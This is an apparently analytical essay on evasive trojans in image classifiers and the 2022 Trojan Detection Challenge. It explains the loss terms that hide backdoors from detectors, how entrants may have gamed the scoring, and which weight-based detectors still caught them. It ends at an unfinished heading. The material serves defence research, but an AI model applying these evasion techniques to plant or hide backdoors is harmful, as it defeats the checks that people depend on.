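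The pattern extends beyond evasive trojans. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on network weights and found that it worked very well across many existing collections of trojaned networks. They also show that sorting the weights within each layer first matters when the networks started from different random weights. Without sorting, the thousandth weight in one network has no particular relation to the thousandth in another, so a linear classifier has nothing consistent to learn unless it uses layer summaries, which don't need sorting.

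### Randomization

The third term, the randomization loss, is meant to break up the shared pattern. At the start of training, the attacker draws a random direction *r* for each network and keeps it fixed. The loss then encourages the difference between the trojaned and the clean network to be small and to point along *r*. Since each network has its own *r*, the changes no longer add up to a common pattern across networks.

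Mazeika, Zou and colleagues use a training term that pushes summary statistics of the parameters, such as each layer's mean and spread, in a random direction. Pushing every individual weight this way would restrict training too much, because the network also has to learn the trigger. Many different sets of weights have the same layer means and spreads, so the network can still learn the trigger when only those statistics are constrained.

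In the example with 400 statistics, suppose each trojaned network still moves a distance of 2, but each statistic shifts by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The shifts now nearly cancel in the total, so the linear detector's AUROC drops to about 50%, which is chance. A detector that adds up the squares of the statistics does slightly better, with an AUROC of about 54%, because any shift away from the average raises the expected square.

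Real statistics are harder for the attacker to work with because they are correlated, and clean networks may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A shift in a random direction will usually include some movement in the directions where clean networks hardly vary. If a statistic varies by only 0.001 among clean networks, a shift of 0.1 up or down is 100 times that variation. A linear detector would miss the shift if half of the trojans moved up and half moved down, but a detector that measured distance from the normal value would catch them all.

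The attacker also can't choose the direction freely, because part of the change has to install the trojan. If half of the original shift in the example is unavoidable and common to all trojans, and randomization affects only the rest, the linear detector would still reach an AUROC of about 76%.

### What the detectors scored

The experiments used four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Mazeika, Zou and colleagues used a small five-layer convolutional network for the MNIST digits, a wide residual network for the CIFAR photographs, and a vision transformer for the traffic signs. For each dataset, they prepared 250 clean networks and 250 networks for trojan attacks, with both patch and blended triggers. They also trained a fresh set of clean networks as starting points. The study used more than 6,000 networks in total.

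The standard and evasive trojans had the same triggers and similar accuracy and attack success rates, so a weaker attack doesn't explain the evasive trojans' advantage.

All six detectors were tested on the evasive trojans. The defender knows what kinds of trigger the attacker draws from, and MNTD and the parameter-statistics detector could train on labelled examples of the evasive trojans themselves. Even with these advantages, the evasive trojans were on the whole harder to detect than the standard ones.

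Mazeika and colleagues report results for closely related trojans in the challenge's evasion track, which used digits. The highest AUROC among the track's three detectors was 94.1% for standard trojans and 73.9% for evasive ones, which the organisers trained without the randomization loss. The drop is large, but the best detector still ranked a trojaned network above a clean one in nearly three out of four pairs. Leaving out the randomization loss probably made the evasive trojans little easier to detect there, because none of the three detectors examines parameters.

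For the challenge's detection track, the organisers mixed all four datasets and both trigger types. The published detectors had these AUROCs on the test set:

| Detector | AUROC on the hard-to-detect trojans |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% |
| MNTD | 63.4% |
| ABS | 62.9% |

The test set contained 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks. On a set that size, guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of trials, so all three detectors clearly did better than chance. The organisers don't give scores for standard trojans on the same mixture, so the table doesn't show how much worse each detector did on evasive ones. They note that recent methods often exceed 90% on existing attacks.

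Implementation also affects detector scores. In *Baseline scores* (amsqr, 2022), a forum thread where a participant asked about other public detectors, the organisers said they had re-implemented Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS, and described both as strong baselines. A low score for an adapted detector can come from the trojan, the adaptation or both.

Two results from the original study were unexpected. Neural Cleanse did very well on blended triggers, although Wang and colleagues had designed it with patches in mind. More importantly here, one of the ICLR reviewers noticed that the parameter-statistics detector caught the evasive trojans *more* easily than the standard ones, even though the attack had made them harder for other detectors to catch.

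Standard trojans may be harder for that detector to catch than evasive ones because each comes from its own full training run. Their weights vary from run to run in the same way as those of clean networks, and the trojan's effect on the weights is small by comparison. The evasive trojans all go through a second stage of training that shifts their weights in a similar direction. If the networks in the reviewer's comparison were trained with the randomization term, as the full method requires, then the term didn't completely remove this shared pattern.

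The study summarises its results with the maximum and the average AUROC over all six detectors. If five detectors score 50% and one scores 98%, the average is 58%, which looks like a success for the attacker, but a defender who uses the detector that scores 98% will catch nearly every trojan. The maximum somewhat overstates the defender's chances, because the defender may not know in advance which detector will do best. A defender with labelled examples can find out by testing all six.

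### What "detector-agnostic" means

Mazeika, Zou and colleagues describe their evasion loss as detector-agnostic. This is true in the narrow sense that the loss includes no detector's score and training never checks whether a network would pass a detector. In the closest earlier work, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022) alternated between training trojans and training a detector against each other.

The training loss contains no detectors, but two detectors influenced its design. The randomization term exists because the parameter-statistics detector caught the earlier version, and the term acts on the same kind of quantity that the detector uses. The specificity term trains the network on images with random triggers to counter a detector that stamps random triggers on images.

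Going through the six detectors one at a time shows how unevenly the loss covers them:

| Detector | Part of the loss that acts on the same evidence |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Task loss, output matching |
| Specificity | Specificity |
| Parameter statistics | Parameter matching, randomization |
| MNTD | Output matching, in part |
| Neural Cleanse | None directly |
| ABS | None directly |

The training loss only partly covers MNTD, whose queries don't have to look like digits, so two networks can agree on every digit but still disagree on a tuned pattern of noise. No term in the loss penalises the small mask that Neural Cleanse looks for or the single neuron that ABS looks for. A lower score on these two detectors is therefore better evidence of general evasion than a lower score on the specificity detector. Consistent with general evasion, Neural Cleanse also became much worse at identifying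 the target label, although Mazeika, Zou and colleagues hadn't designed the attack to hide it.

Even Neural Cleanse and ABS are not strictly held-out detectors, because a researcher who can see all six detectors' scores while developing an attack can keep the changes that help and drop those that don't. Nothing suggests that Mazeika, Zou and colleagues tuned their method against either one, but a stricter test would have finalized the attack before choosing the detectors.

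### The reviewers' objections

According to the reading notes *论文阅读笔记*, the ICLR reviewers complained that the study compared its trojans only with the BadNets patch attack and the blended attack. Both were already known to be easy to detect, and both work by poisoning training data, which takes less control than the evasive method needs. The study didn't compare its method with any of the evasive trojans that other researchers had published for attackers who control the whole training process.

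Beating BadNets doesn't show that the method beats other evasive attacks. But because the triggers are the same and the success rates similar, the comparison does show that an attacker with more control over training can produce a network that is harder for most of the tested detectors to recognise. It doesn't separate the effect of the three evasion terms from the effect of starting with a clean network.

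The reviewers also thought that better detectors were available. Neural Cleanse and ABS dated from 2019. One good detector is enough to show that a trojan is detectable, but evidence that a trojan is hard to detect is only as strong as the detectors that failed to find it. The study is therefore a fair test of whether well-known detectors generalise, but it provides only weak evidence about how hard detection is, which is the question in its title.

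Another complaint was that the study used the 1-Wasserstein distance without explaining its use in detail or how the loss approximates the infimum over pairings. The loss can be justified as an upper bound, because any fixed pairing gives an average distance at least as large as the infimum. If that average is small, the Wasserstein distance is too. The stronger objection is that a small Wasserstein distance doesn't make networks indistinguishable. The bound applies to the distance the attacker chose to measure, and the example with 400 statistics shows that a small distance doesn't guarantee a low AUROC.

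One reviewer asked why the method matches output logits and not, for example, the activations in the second-to-last layer. Matching outputs leaves those activations free to differ, and a detector that examines internal activations, as ABS does in its first stage, could find the difference. Keeping the parameters close to the clean network's restricts the activations somewhat, but a small change in weights can have a large effect on one neuron, and a few such effects on triggered images are enough for a trojan.

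The same reviewer wondered whether ordinary fine-tuning could remove a trojan from a network that matched a clean one so closely. The writer of the reading notes also criticises the study for not testing fine-tuning or fine-pruning, a defence that deletes neurons with little activity on clean images and then retrains the rest. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign trojan survived retraining, but they trained it without a penalty on how far the weights moved. If smaller weight changes are easier to undo, making a trojan harder to detect may also make it easier to erase by accident.

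## What happened in the evasive-trojans track of the 2022 challenge?

The best of three detectors still scored 73.9% against the organisers' own evasive trojans. In the evasive-trojans track, outside teams tried to design trojans that would lower that score.

The contest was part of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and had five tracks in two rounds. In the Primary Round, teams could detect trojaned networks, predict their target labels, locate their triggers, or build evasive trojans. The Final Round's only task was to detect trojans that the organisers had made with one of the best evasion methods. Mazeika and colleagues report that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made submissions.

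CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), a listing on the platform that hosted both years' contests, shows 66 participants in the 2022 evasion track and 175 in the detection track. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page lists $5,000 for the best evasion entry and $10,000 for the best detector. The results come from a small field competing for modest prizes, so a well-funded attacker might do better.

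### Two hundred trojans to order

Each team downloaded 200 clean networks trained on MNIST digits and 200 attack specifications, each giving a trigger and a target label. The team then trained one trojaned network per specification, using any procedure it chose, and uploaded the weights.

According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the server rejected any submission whose average attack success rate was below 97%. Because the threshold applied to the average, a team could in principle have included six trojans that worked only 10% of the time, provided the other 194 always worked. Six networks are too few to move an AUROC by more than three points, so this gap in the rules can't explain the results. The rules set no separate minimum for accuracy on ordinary digits, but a network that misread too many of them would be easier for the accuracy detector to catch.

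The organisers had trained 600 clean networks. Teams could download 200, and the server compared submissions with another 200 during development and the remaining 200 in the final test. To do well, a team's trojans had to resemble clean networks in general, not just the 200 it had downloaded.

Teams could make five submissions a day from 19 July, or about 450 scored attempts before the final test opened on 17 October (*Trojan Detection Challenge*, CodaLab, 2022). In the final week, each team had five attempts in total. The leaderboard was private and only a team's best attempt counted, an organiser explained in *Test phase has started* (mmazeika, 2022). The organiser also reminded teams that they could keep testing their trojans on their own machines with code from the starter kit.

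The hidden leaderboard and the fresh clean networks made it hard to tune an entry to the final test set. But none of the three detectors was held out. They stayed the same from July to October, and every team could run them as often as it wanted.

### Scores near 50%

A submission's score was the highest AUROC that MNTD, the accuracy detector or the specificity detector achieved on it, and lower was better.

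| Trojans | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Di Tang (first place) | 49.3% |
| NJUST (second place) | 52.6% |
| HRI (third place) | 54.2% |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |

The drop from 73.9% to around 50% is much too large to be luck, but the order of the top three could be. All three winning scores lie within the 44% to 56% that guessing usually produces on this many networks, and the best-of-five rule adds a little more luck. HRI could easily have come first in a rerun with new clean networks.

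A score of 49.3% is slightly lower than expected from perfect hiding. If three independent detectors all performed at chance, the highest of their AUROCs would average about 52.4%, because the best of three chance results is usually above 50%. All three would score 49.3% or lower only about 7% of the time. The low score could be due to chance, but the scoring rule gave teams a reason to aim for it.

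### The reward for going below 50%

The accuracy and specificity detectors are fixed formulas. Neither learns from examples, so neither can discover that its scores have the wrong sign.

Suppose a team's trojaned networks classify ordinary digits slightly better than clean networks do, so the accuracy detector's AUROC falls to 20%, while the specificity detector scores 35% and MNTD 50%. The contest score is then 50%, the same as for perfect evasion, even though a defender could reverse the two fixed detectors to get 80% and 65%, and could pick out most of the trojans by accuracy alone.

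A team could gain from this under the contest's rule. Trojans that were truly at chance on all three detectors would average 52.4%, as calculated above. If the team pushed the two fixed detectors' scores far below 50%, only MNTD's score would matter, and the average would fall to 50%. That 2.4-point difference is about as large as the gaps between the prize-winning places.

Mazeika and colleagues call the scoring flaw unforeseen, although they had known since the first days of the contest that loopholes were possible. In July a participant found one in the detection track's networks, and the organisers responded with *Addition to the competition rules* (mmazeika, 2022), banning giveaways such as a stored counter of training batches and warning that other loopholes might exist. The new rule covered flaws in the network files, not in the scoring.

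A better rule would have counted a fixed detector's AUROC of *a* as the larger of *a* and 1 − *a*. Mazeika and colleagues don't give corrected scores or separate scores for the three detectors, but they say that after they accounted for the flaw, all the winning methods still outperformed the organisers' evasive trojans. If the figure to beat was still 73.9%, the fixed detectors' AUROCs on the winning entries can't have fallen below about 26%, because anything lower would have counted as more than 73.9%.

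The corrected scores of the winning entries lie somewhere between 50% and 74%. At the upper end, the teams would have improved very little on the organisers' trojans except against MNTD. The corrected results no longer support the claim that the winners reduced *all three* detectors to chance.

A defender wouldn't need labelled trojans to exploit the reversed signal either. They can learn the normal range of accuracy from clean networks from the same source, then flag networks above or below it.

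### MNTD learned from the submissions and still failed

The flaw doesn't affect the result for MNTD, because MNTD learns from labelled examples which outputs indicate a trojan. If trojaned networks gave unusually clean-looking outputs for its queries, MNTD would learn to count those outputs as evidence of a trojan.

The server trained and tested MNTD on each team's submission using five-fold cross-validation. It divided the 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks into five groups, trained MNTD on four, and tested it on the fifth. It repeated this until every group had been the test group once, then averaged the five AUROCs. If the groups were equal, the server trained MNTD each time on 160 trojaned networks and tested it on 40 others made by the same method.

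The organisers call this a white-box setting, meaning that the detector can train on the attack. Security researchers more often use the phrase for an attacker who can see the defence. In the contest, the attackers knew MNTD's design and could train their own copies, but they couldn't know the final detector's parameters because the server trained that detector after they submitted.

Previous attacks on MNTD had an easier target. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the trojans that always evaded MNTD faced a version that stayed fixed while the attacker adapted. In the contest, the detector was updated last, using examples of the new trojans, and the winning entries still reduced its performance to chance. As far as Mazeika and colleagues know, nobody had completely fooled MNTD under these conditions before.

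The result is surprising, but MNTD was trained on only 320 networks in each round, whereas Xu and colleagues had used 4,096. The 320 were more relevant, since half of them came from the attack under test, but MNTD also has to tune ten query images and may need more networks to do so. Nobody has reported how it scores when trained on several thousand of NJUST's trojans.

The other limit is that an AUROC of 50% on MNTD shows only that MNTD did not separate the trojaned networks from clean ones, not that the networks behaved alike. MNTD examines only a network's outputs, as do the accuracy and specificity detectors. If reversing those two detectors would have exposed the submitted trojans, then the trojans' outputs did differ from those of clean networks, and MNTD missed the difference. It may have been unable to detect it, because an advantage of a few correct digits in 10,000 shows up only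 across thousands of images, and MNTD uses ten.

### How the winners did it

Mazeika and colleagues describe the winning detectors in some detail but not the winning attacks. Prize-winners had to share their code with the organisers but could choose whether to release it publicly. NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022) lists a ten-minute talk on the evasion track at the contest's workshop.

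Both fixed detectors tend to score above 50% on ordinary trojans, but they scored below 50% on some of the submitted ones. At least some teams had therefore probably optimised their trojans against the scoring detectors, and not just for a general resemblance to clean networks.

The winning team was named after Di Tang, a researcher at Indiana University. In the month of the final test, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, proposed a general measure of how far a trojan departs from a network's normal task. The contest entry may or may not have used the attack in that paper, but the paper shows how Tang was thinking about evasion at the time.

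Tang and colleagues treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input and a label. The normal task has a distribution *D*, and the trojaned task has a distribution *D′*, in which triggered images appear with the attacker's label. The distance between them is

*d*(*D*, *D′*) = sup (E_*D* *h*(*x*, *y*) − E_*D′* *h*(*x*, *y*)),

where *h* is any function that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and the supremum is the value for the best such function. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Tang and colleagues prove that, when triggered images are at least as common in the trojaned task as in the normal one, the distance equals the total probability that the trojaned task adds to particular pairs of triggered image and label.

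Suppose triggered images make up 10% of the trojaned task, and all of them get the label 8.

- If such images never occur in ordinary data, the distance is 0.10.
- If they make up 4% of ordinary data, where they are read as 3s, the distance is still 0.10, because the pair of that image and the label 8 is still entirely new.
- If the trojaned network also becomes less certain, giving the 8 a probability of 60% and the 3 a probability of 40%, the distance falls to 0.06.

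Lower certainty wouldn't have helped in the first case either, since every pair there is new regardless of its label. To reduce the distance, an attacker has to make both the inputs and the outputs more similar to the normal task. Tang and colleagues found that existing stealthy attacks mostly failed to do this and so reduced the distance only marginally. Their own attack trains a trojan under a chosen limit on the distance. They tested it on four datasets against six detectors, with five earlier attacks for comparison, and found that trojans with a smaller distance from the normal task were harder to detect.

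The contest fits this measure poorly. The specifications fixed the triggers, which were random patterns that practically never occur in images of digits, so no team could reduce the distance by much. The winning trojans still reduced MNTD to chance. The best function *h* scores triggered images, which a model-level detector doesn't have. A trojan can therefore be far from the normal task by this measure and still be hard to find without knowing the trigger.

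### The case for building harder trojans

The track paid people to make trojans harder to detect, and an attacker could use whatever it produced. Mazeika and colleagues raise this objection themselves and compare the track to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

The organisers reply that new attacks in this field have regularly led to defences that neutralise them. They add that they designed the contest for researchers, released resources for building on it, and used only small toy networks in the track. They also argue that if serious undetectable trojans are possible, it is better to know, so that defenders can work out who could mount such an attack and how to limit the damage.

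The record of attack and defence is the best of these arguments, and the Final Round gave it some support, since new detectors caught trojans made with NJUST's method. But it is still an argument from experience, and a new defence may come too late for someone who has already installed a trojaned network. Releasing resources helps both attackers and defenders. Anyone can download the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) dataset for the track, which contains contest material but not the winners' code.

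Restricting the track to MNIST digits made the submitted networks harmless, but it did less to keep attackers from using the technique elsewhere. The organisers had already used their own evasive training on photograph and traffic-sign classifiers, so an attacker had no reason to think it worked only on MNIST.

The organisers also had a longer-term reason to run the contest. The Trojan Detection Challenge home page describes trojans as the closest modern analogue of a "treacherous turn", in which a future AI system behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control. On that view, researchers need to practise on trojans built to resist detection.

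## Did the evasion carry over to detectors the trojans were not built against?

In the Final Round of the 2022 challenge, evasion carried over to Neural Cleanse and ABS, two published detectors that were not used to score the evasion track. But it failed almost completely against detectors that teams had developed during the contest.

For this round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers. Half were clean, and half contained trojans inserted with the method of NJUST, the runner-up in the evasion track. The organisers had promised on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page to use the winner's method, and Mazeika and colleagues don't explain the change. The change probably mattered little, because the gap between the two teams' scores was small enough to be due to chance. But it meant that Di Tang's team, which had won the evasion track, could enter the Final Round as a defender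 against trojans made with another team's method.

For comparison, the detection track of the Primary Round used the organisers' own evasive trojans, in classifiers for digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The table gives the AUROCs for both rounds. A dash means the team wasn't among the three that Mazeika and colleagues list for that round.

| Detector | Detection track | Final Round |
|---|---|---|
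| Di Tang | – | 100.00% |
| IUB | – | 100.00% |
| Exness | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| QCRI | 99.96% | – |
| HRI | 99.5% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |

Pairing each of the 500 trojaned networks with each of the 500 clean ones gives 250,000 pairs to rank. In the Final Round, Neural Cleanse ranked about 99,000 of them wrongly and Exness about 750. A single trojaned network that Exness scored as cleaner than every clean one would account for 500 of those 750 errors.

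### The two detectors that the evasion track left out

MNTD scored near 50%, as expected, since the evasion track had rewarded teams for fooling it. Neural Cleanse and ABS are a better test of whether the evasion carried over. ABS scored 49.0%, well within the 46% to 54% range that guessing usually produces on this many networks. Neural Cleanse ranked the trojaned network above the clean one in about three out of five pairs, which is better than chance but little help in deciding whether to accept a network.

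Trojans built to evade MNTD, an accuracy check and a specificity check also largely evaded a search for small triggers and fully evaded a search for suspicious neurons. High specificity may be part of the reason, because it leaves fewer patterns for a trigger search to find.

The two held-out detectors give only limited evidence that the evasion carried over. Both base their final decision on a recovered trigger, so one weakness could explain both failures. NJUST could also have tested its trojans on them privately, because the challenge's website named them as baselines, although nothing suggests that it did.

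It is also unclear whether the organisers' versions of Neural Cleanse and ABS worked as intended. In *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022), a forum thread from the week before the Final Round, an organiser wrote that they had not yet asked the detectors' original designers to check these versions. However, the adapted ABS scored 62.9% in the detection track, so it wasn't completely broken.

All three published detectors scored 13 to 14 points lower in the Final Round than in the detection track. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that NJUST's trojans were harder to detect than the organisers' own. They probably were, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the detection track mixed four image datasets and the Final Round used only digits.

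Mixing datasets can lower an AUROC by itself. Suppose a detector gives clean digit classifiers a score of 1 and trojaned ones 2, but gives clean photograph classifiers 3 and trojaned ones 4. It separates each kind perfectly, but in an even mixture it ranks every clean photograph classifier above every trojaned digit classifier, so its AUROC drops to 75%. Neural Cleanse could easily have this problem, because the largest anomaly index among 100 labels tends to be higher than the largest among 10, even in clean networks. Mazeika and colleagues don't report scores for each dataset.

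Detection scores also depend on which triggers are drawn. When the organisers replaced the detection track's validation set in July, MNTD scored 9 points lower on the new networks than on the old ones. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022), an organiser attributed this to random variation in the triggers and target labels. If a new draw can lower a detector's score by 9 points, a fall of 13 or 14 is only moderate evidence that NJUST's method caused it.

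### Reading the weights

Two of the successful teams, Exness and IUB, built detectors that examine a network's parameters directly.

The Exness team's regressors work from summary statistics of each layer, so they have few values to fit. Suppose a digit classifier has ten arrays of parameters and the detector takes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each. The detector then describes the whole network with 40 numbers. A linear regression on those numbers fits 40 coefficients and a constant, instead of a coefficient for every weight in the network.

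IUB instead ran a deep time-series classifier over the parameters themselves. These classifiers normally work on recordings, such as a heartbeat measured many times a second. Mazeika and colleagues don't describe IUB's design, but a common kind slides small learned filters along the sequence. A filter of width nine multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine learned numbers, adds up the results, moves one step along and repeats. It has only nine numbers to learn, even on a sequence of 100,000 weights. It can also respond to the same local pattern wherever it appears, which helps when corresponding neurons sit in different places in different networks.

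Mazeika and colleagues found the success of both approaches surprising, given how many weights a network has.

Both could work on trojans that passed MNTD because networks with the same outputs can have different weights. If installing a trojan tends to produce weights that ordinary training rarely produces, a detector can identify the trojaned network even when its outputs look normal.

A defender who reads the weights also doesn't have to find the trigger, because the trojan must be stored somewhere in the parameters and the defender has all of them. But any two clean networks have different weights too, so the defender needs to find a way that trojaned networks consistently differ from clean ones.

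The evasion track scored only outputs, so NJUST had little reason to remove such a difference.

Reading the weights wasn't entirely new by November 2022 either. The similar parameter-statistics detector in the organisers' companion paper probably came from the team at Exness, a trading company. Pavel Pleskov of Exness co-wrote the paper, and the company's article *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) describes the paper as based on the team's work.

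The scores can't all be credited to the weights, because Exness and HRI both used trigger inversion as part of their approaches. According to Exness's article, its team found three different solutions to the main task over the four months. Mazeika and colleagues don't list traffic signs among the datasets on which the parameter statistics did well, and they don't describe Di Tang's detector. IUB presumably stands for Indiana University Bloomington, and Di Tang also worked at Indiana University, so the two perfect scores may not have been reached independently.

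### What the entrants knew about NJUST's trojans

The organisers gave entrants no labelled examples of NJUST's trojans. In *Final Round Dataset* (mmazeika, 2022), an organiser explained that they had left out a training set on purpose, to test existing detectors and see how well these coped when the method of inserting trojans changed. On the *Tracks* page, the organisers told teams to use their earlier methods "without modification". They posted the networks on 1 November, and teams had from 2 to 5 November to make five submissions, according to CodaLab's page for the detection track.

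Teams did have labelled examples of similar trojans. The detection track's training set contained 125 clean digit classifiers and 125 trojaned with the organisers' evasive method. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* allowed teams to combine the data from all tracks, which brought the total to 375 trojaned and 325 clean digit classifiers. The Final Round drew its triggers and target labels from the same distribution as the detection track, so for a detector trained on the digit classifiers, the main change was how the trojans were inserted.

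The detectors and NJUST's attack were developed over the same months, and neither side could study the other's work. This makes the Final Round a cleaner test than one in which the defenders adapt last. A detector trained only on the organisers' trojans that still scored 100% on NJUST's would have generalised very well.

But the entrants may have learned something from the Final Round networks too. In August, Pleskov had started the forum thread *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* (pavel.pleskov, 2022), and an organiser replied that teams could use the unlabelled validation or test networks for this. Pseudo-labelling means treating a detector's confident predictions as if they were true labels. Suppose a detector scores the 1,000 Final Round networks, and 90 of the 100 most suspicious contain trojans, while 90 of the 100 least suspicious are clean. The team can then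 retrain the detector on those 200 networks. One label in ten is wrong, but the training data now includes examples of the new trojans.

The rules also allowed clustering, which needs even less. If the weight statistics of the 1,000 networks form two separate groups, a team only has to work out which group contains the trojans. It could submit both possible answers and still have three submissions left.

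No source reports whether any team did this in the Final Round, and the instruction to leave methods unmodified makes it less likely. However, neither Di Tang's team nor IUB finished in the top three of the detection track. Their detectors may have been excellent on digits but weaker on the other datasets, or the teams may have adjusted them in the meantime. Whether a detector relies on clustering matters to anyone who wants to use it, because a person who downloads a single network has no batch of 1,000 to cluster.

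### The trojan or the extra training?

In the detection track, the trojaned and clean networks probably differed in their training history as well as in whether they contained a trojan. Every evasive trojaned network went through a second stage of training, but neither the organisers' report nor the *Tracks* page mentions any further training for the clean networks. If they received none, a weight-based detector could reach a near-perfect score by recognising the second stage of training rather than the trojan itself.

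Further training changes the weights even when there is nothing new to learn. If a classifier gives the correct digit a logit of 10 and the other nine digits 0, its answer is already right, but multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1.1 raises the correct logit to 11 and cuts the cross-entropy loss by about 63%. Further training therefore tends to keep enlarging the weights unless something limits their growth. The organisers' similarity losses did limit it, but a regression can add up the small shifts that remain in many statistics.

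The July loophole is weak evidence that the trojaned and clean networks trained for different lengths of time. In response to it, the organisers banned detectors from using the stored counter of training batches. That counter can give away a trojan only if its values differ between the two groups, and unequal training is the obvious cause of such a difference. But the organisers didn't say which giveaway the participant had found. The rule that banned the counter allows every feature derived from the trained parameters, so a team could still use a detector that picked up the effect of extra batches on the weights.

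The ICLR reviewer's observation that the parameter-statistics detector caught evasive trojans more easily than standard ones fits this explanation as well.

The success on NJUST's trojans does not rule out the artefact, even though these came from a different method. The organisers of the evasion track supplied as many clean networks as attack specifications, which made it natural for teams to turn each clean network into a trojaned one. If NJUST did so, its trojans went through a second stage of training, as the organisers' had. A detector of extra training would then carry over from one set to the other without any labelled examples.

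However, Huster and colleagues found that weights separated trojaned from clean networks in several collections where both kinds had been fine-tuned from the same starting model. A trojan can therefore leave a trace in the weights separate from the effects of fine-tuning. But those collections weren't built around trojans trained to resemble clean networks, so the result isn't evidence that an evasive trojan leaves a trace large enough to produce the contest's scores.

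To settle the question, the control group of clean networks would have to go through the full second stage, with the same number of batches and the same stamped images, but the correct label on every image. If the winning detectors rated these networks as trojaned, that would mean the detectors had learned to recognise the extra training.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) presents MIST, a detector that needs a clean reference version of a network and rechecks the network after fine-tuning. The experiments include a few rounds of harmless fine-tuning, but how MIST behaves over a long series of updates is still an open question.

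Outsiders can run part of this control on the detection track's training networks, which have public labels. This is harder for the Final Round. In *Full dataset release after competition close* (rmb8, 2022), an organiser promised to release the true labels, but another user was still asking for them in November 2023. The Trojan Detection Challenge home page announces labels only for the validation networks, and NJUST did not have to publish its code.

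People often fine-tune downloaded networks for new tasks, and this is usually harmless. A detector that reacts to fine-tuning would flag all these networks and miss a trojan that an attacker had installed in a single training run.

### How much the organisers' conclusion covers

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors "is not a strong assurance of evasiveness against all possible detectors". The doubt about fine-tuning doesn't weaken this conclusion, because it needs only one counterexample to support it. NJUST's networks had reduced two of three well-known detectors to chance, but other detectors could still tell them from clean networks. An attacker who had relied on the scores from the first three would have been caught, whatever difference the other detectors picked up. The detection track provides another counterexample.

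They also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be hard to insert a trojan "without leaving a large mark on network parameters", and call this good news for defenders. The contest supports this claim much less well. If the mark came from the extra training, it is little evidence about trojans. If the trojan itself caused the mark, the contest still can't show that removing it is difficult, because entrants in the evasion track had no reason to try.

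Their main conclusion is less reassuring for someone buying a network than for a researcher. A buyer who ran the three published detectors on one of NJUST's networks in early November 2022 would have learned almost nothing about whether to trust it. Better detectors already existed, but only the contest teams had them. At least one didn't take a large laboratory to develop, since Pleskov's team ran all its experiments on a home-built computer on his balcony.

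The contest closed on 5 November before the attackers had another turn, so NJUST had no chance to train new trojans against the detectors that had caught its old ones.

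## What changes when a detector can train on the evasive trojans?

If the 2022 challenge had continued, attackers and defenders could have kept retraining against each other in turn. Sahabandu and colleagues modeled this exchange as a formal game in 2022 and tested it on more datasets and detectors in 2024. They argue that the attacker eventually wins. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, because in most settings the detector recovered much of its accuracy when it trained last.

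### The alternating game

On the detector's turn, clean and trojaned networks process random images made of Gaussian noise, and the detector trains to tell their outputs apart. On the attacker's turn, the trojaned network trains until the current detector mistakes its outputs for a clean network's, while it still classifies ordinary images correctly and responds to the trigger. The two sides pull the same quantity in opposite directions, which is why Sahabandu and colleagues call the resulting networks min-max trojans:

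min over *f*, max over *h* of E[log(1 − *h*(*z*ₜ))] + E[log *h*(*z*₀)] + *L*(trojan) + *L*(task).

Here *z*ₜ is an output of the trojaned network *f*, *z*₀ is an output of a clean network, and *h*(*z*) is the detector's estimate of the probability that an output *z* came from a clean network. The detector raises the first two terms by scoring clean outputs near 1 and trojaned outputs near 0. The attacker lowers the first term by making the detector score trojaned outputs near 1. This is the same contest as in a GAN, with the trojaned network as the generator.

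The proof that the attacker wins has two steps. Suppose the trojaned network stays fixed, and let *q*ₜ(*z*) and *q*₀(*z*) be how often trojaned and clean networks produce the output *z*. The best possible detector is then

*h*(*z*) = *q*₀(*z*) / (*q*ₜ(*z*) + *q*₀(*z*)).

If an output is three times as common from trojaned networks as from clean ones, this detector gives it a probability of 1/4 of being clean. In the second step, the attacker plays against this best detector. Apart from a constant, the first two terms then measure how far *q*ₜ and *q*₀ each lie from their average, and they are lowest when the two distributions are identical. In that case, the best detector gives every output a probability of 1/2 of being clean, which is no better than chance.

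### What the proof leaves out

The second step finds where the two detection terms are lowest, but it doesn't show that a network can reach that point while also minimising the trojan and task losses. Sahabandu and colleagues point out that the detection terms depend only on noise images and the other two only on real ones, but the same weights process both. The goals may still be nearly compatible, since a network has many weights and Gaussian noise is extremely unlikely to produce a triggered digit. This gives reason to expect the attack to work well, but doesn't prove that it works perfectly.

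Two networks with identical output distributions can also still be told apart by a detector that knows which image produced each output. The detector in the proof doesn't know this, and it judges one output at a time. Suppose a clean network reads noise image A as a 3 and noise image B as a 5, while a trojaned network does the reverse. Both networks produce one 3 and one 5, so the proof's detector can't separate them. MNTD could, because it records the outputs for its ten queries in a fixed order.

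The detector in the game uses only the network's outputs, so the result doesn't apply to detectors that inspect the weights. The attacker also knows the mean and standard deviation of the detector's noise images. In the 2022 version, Sahabandu and colleagues list both restrictions as open problems and suggest that access to a network's intermediate layers would help the detector.

### When the detector moves last

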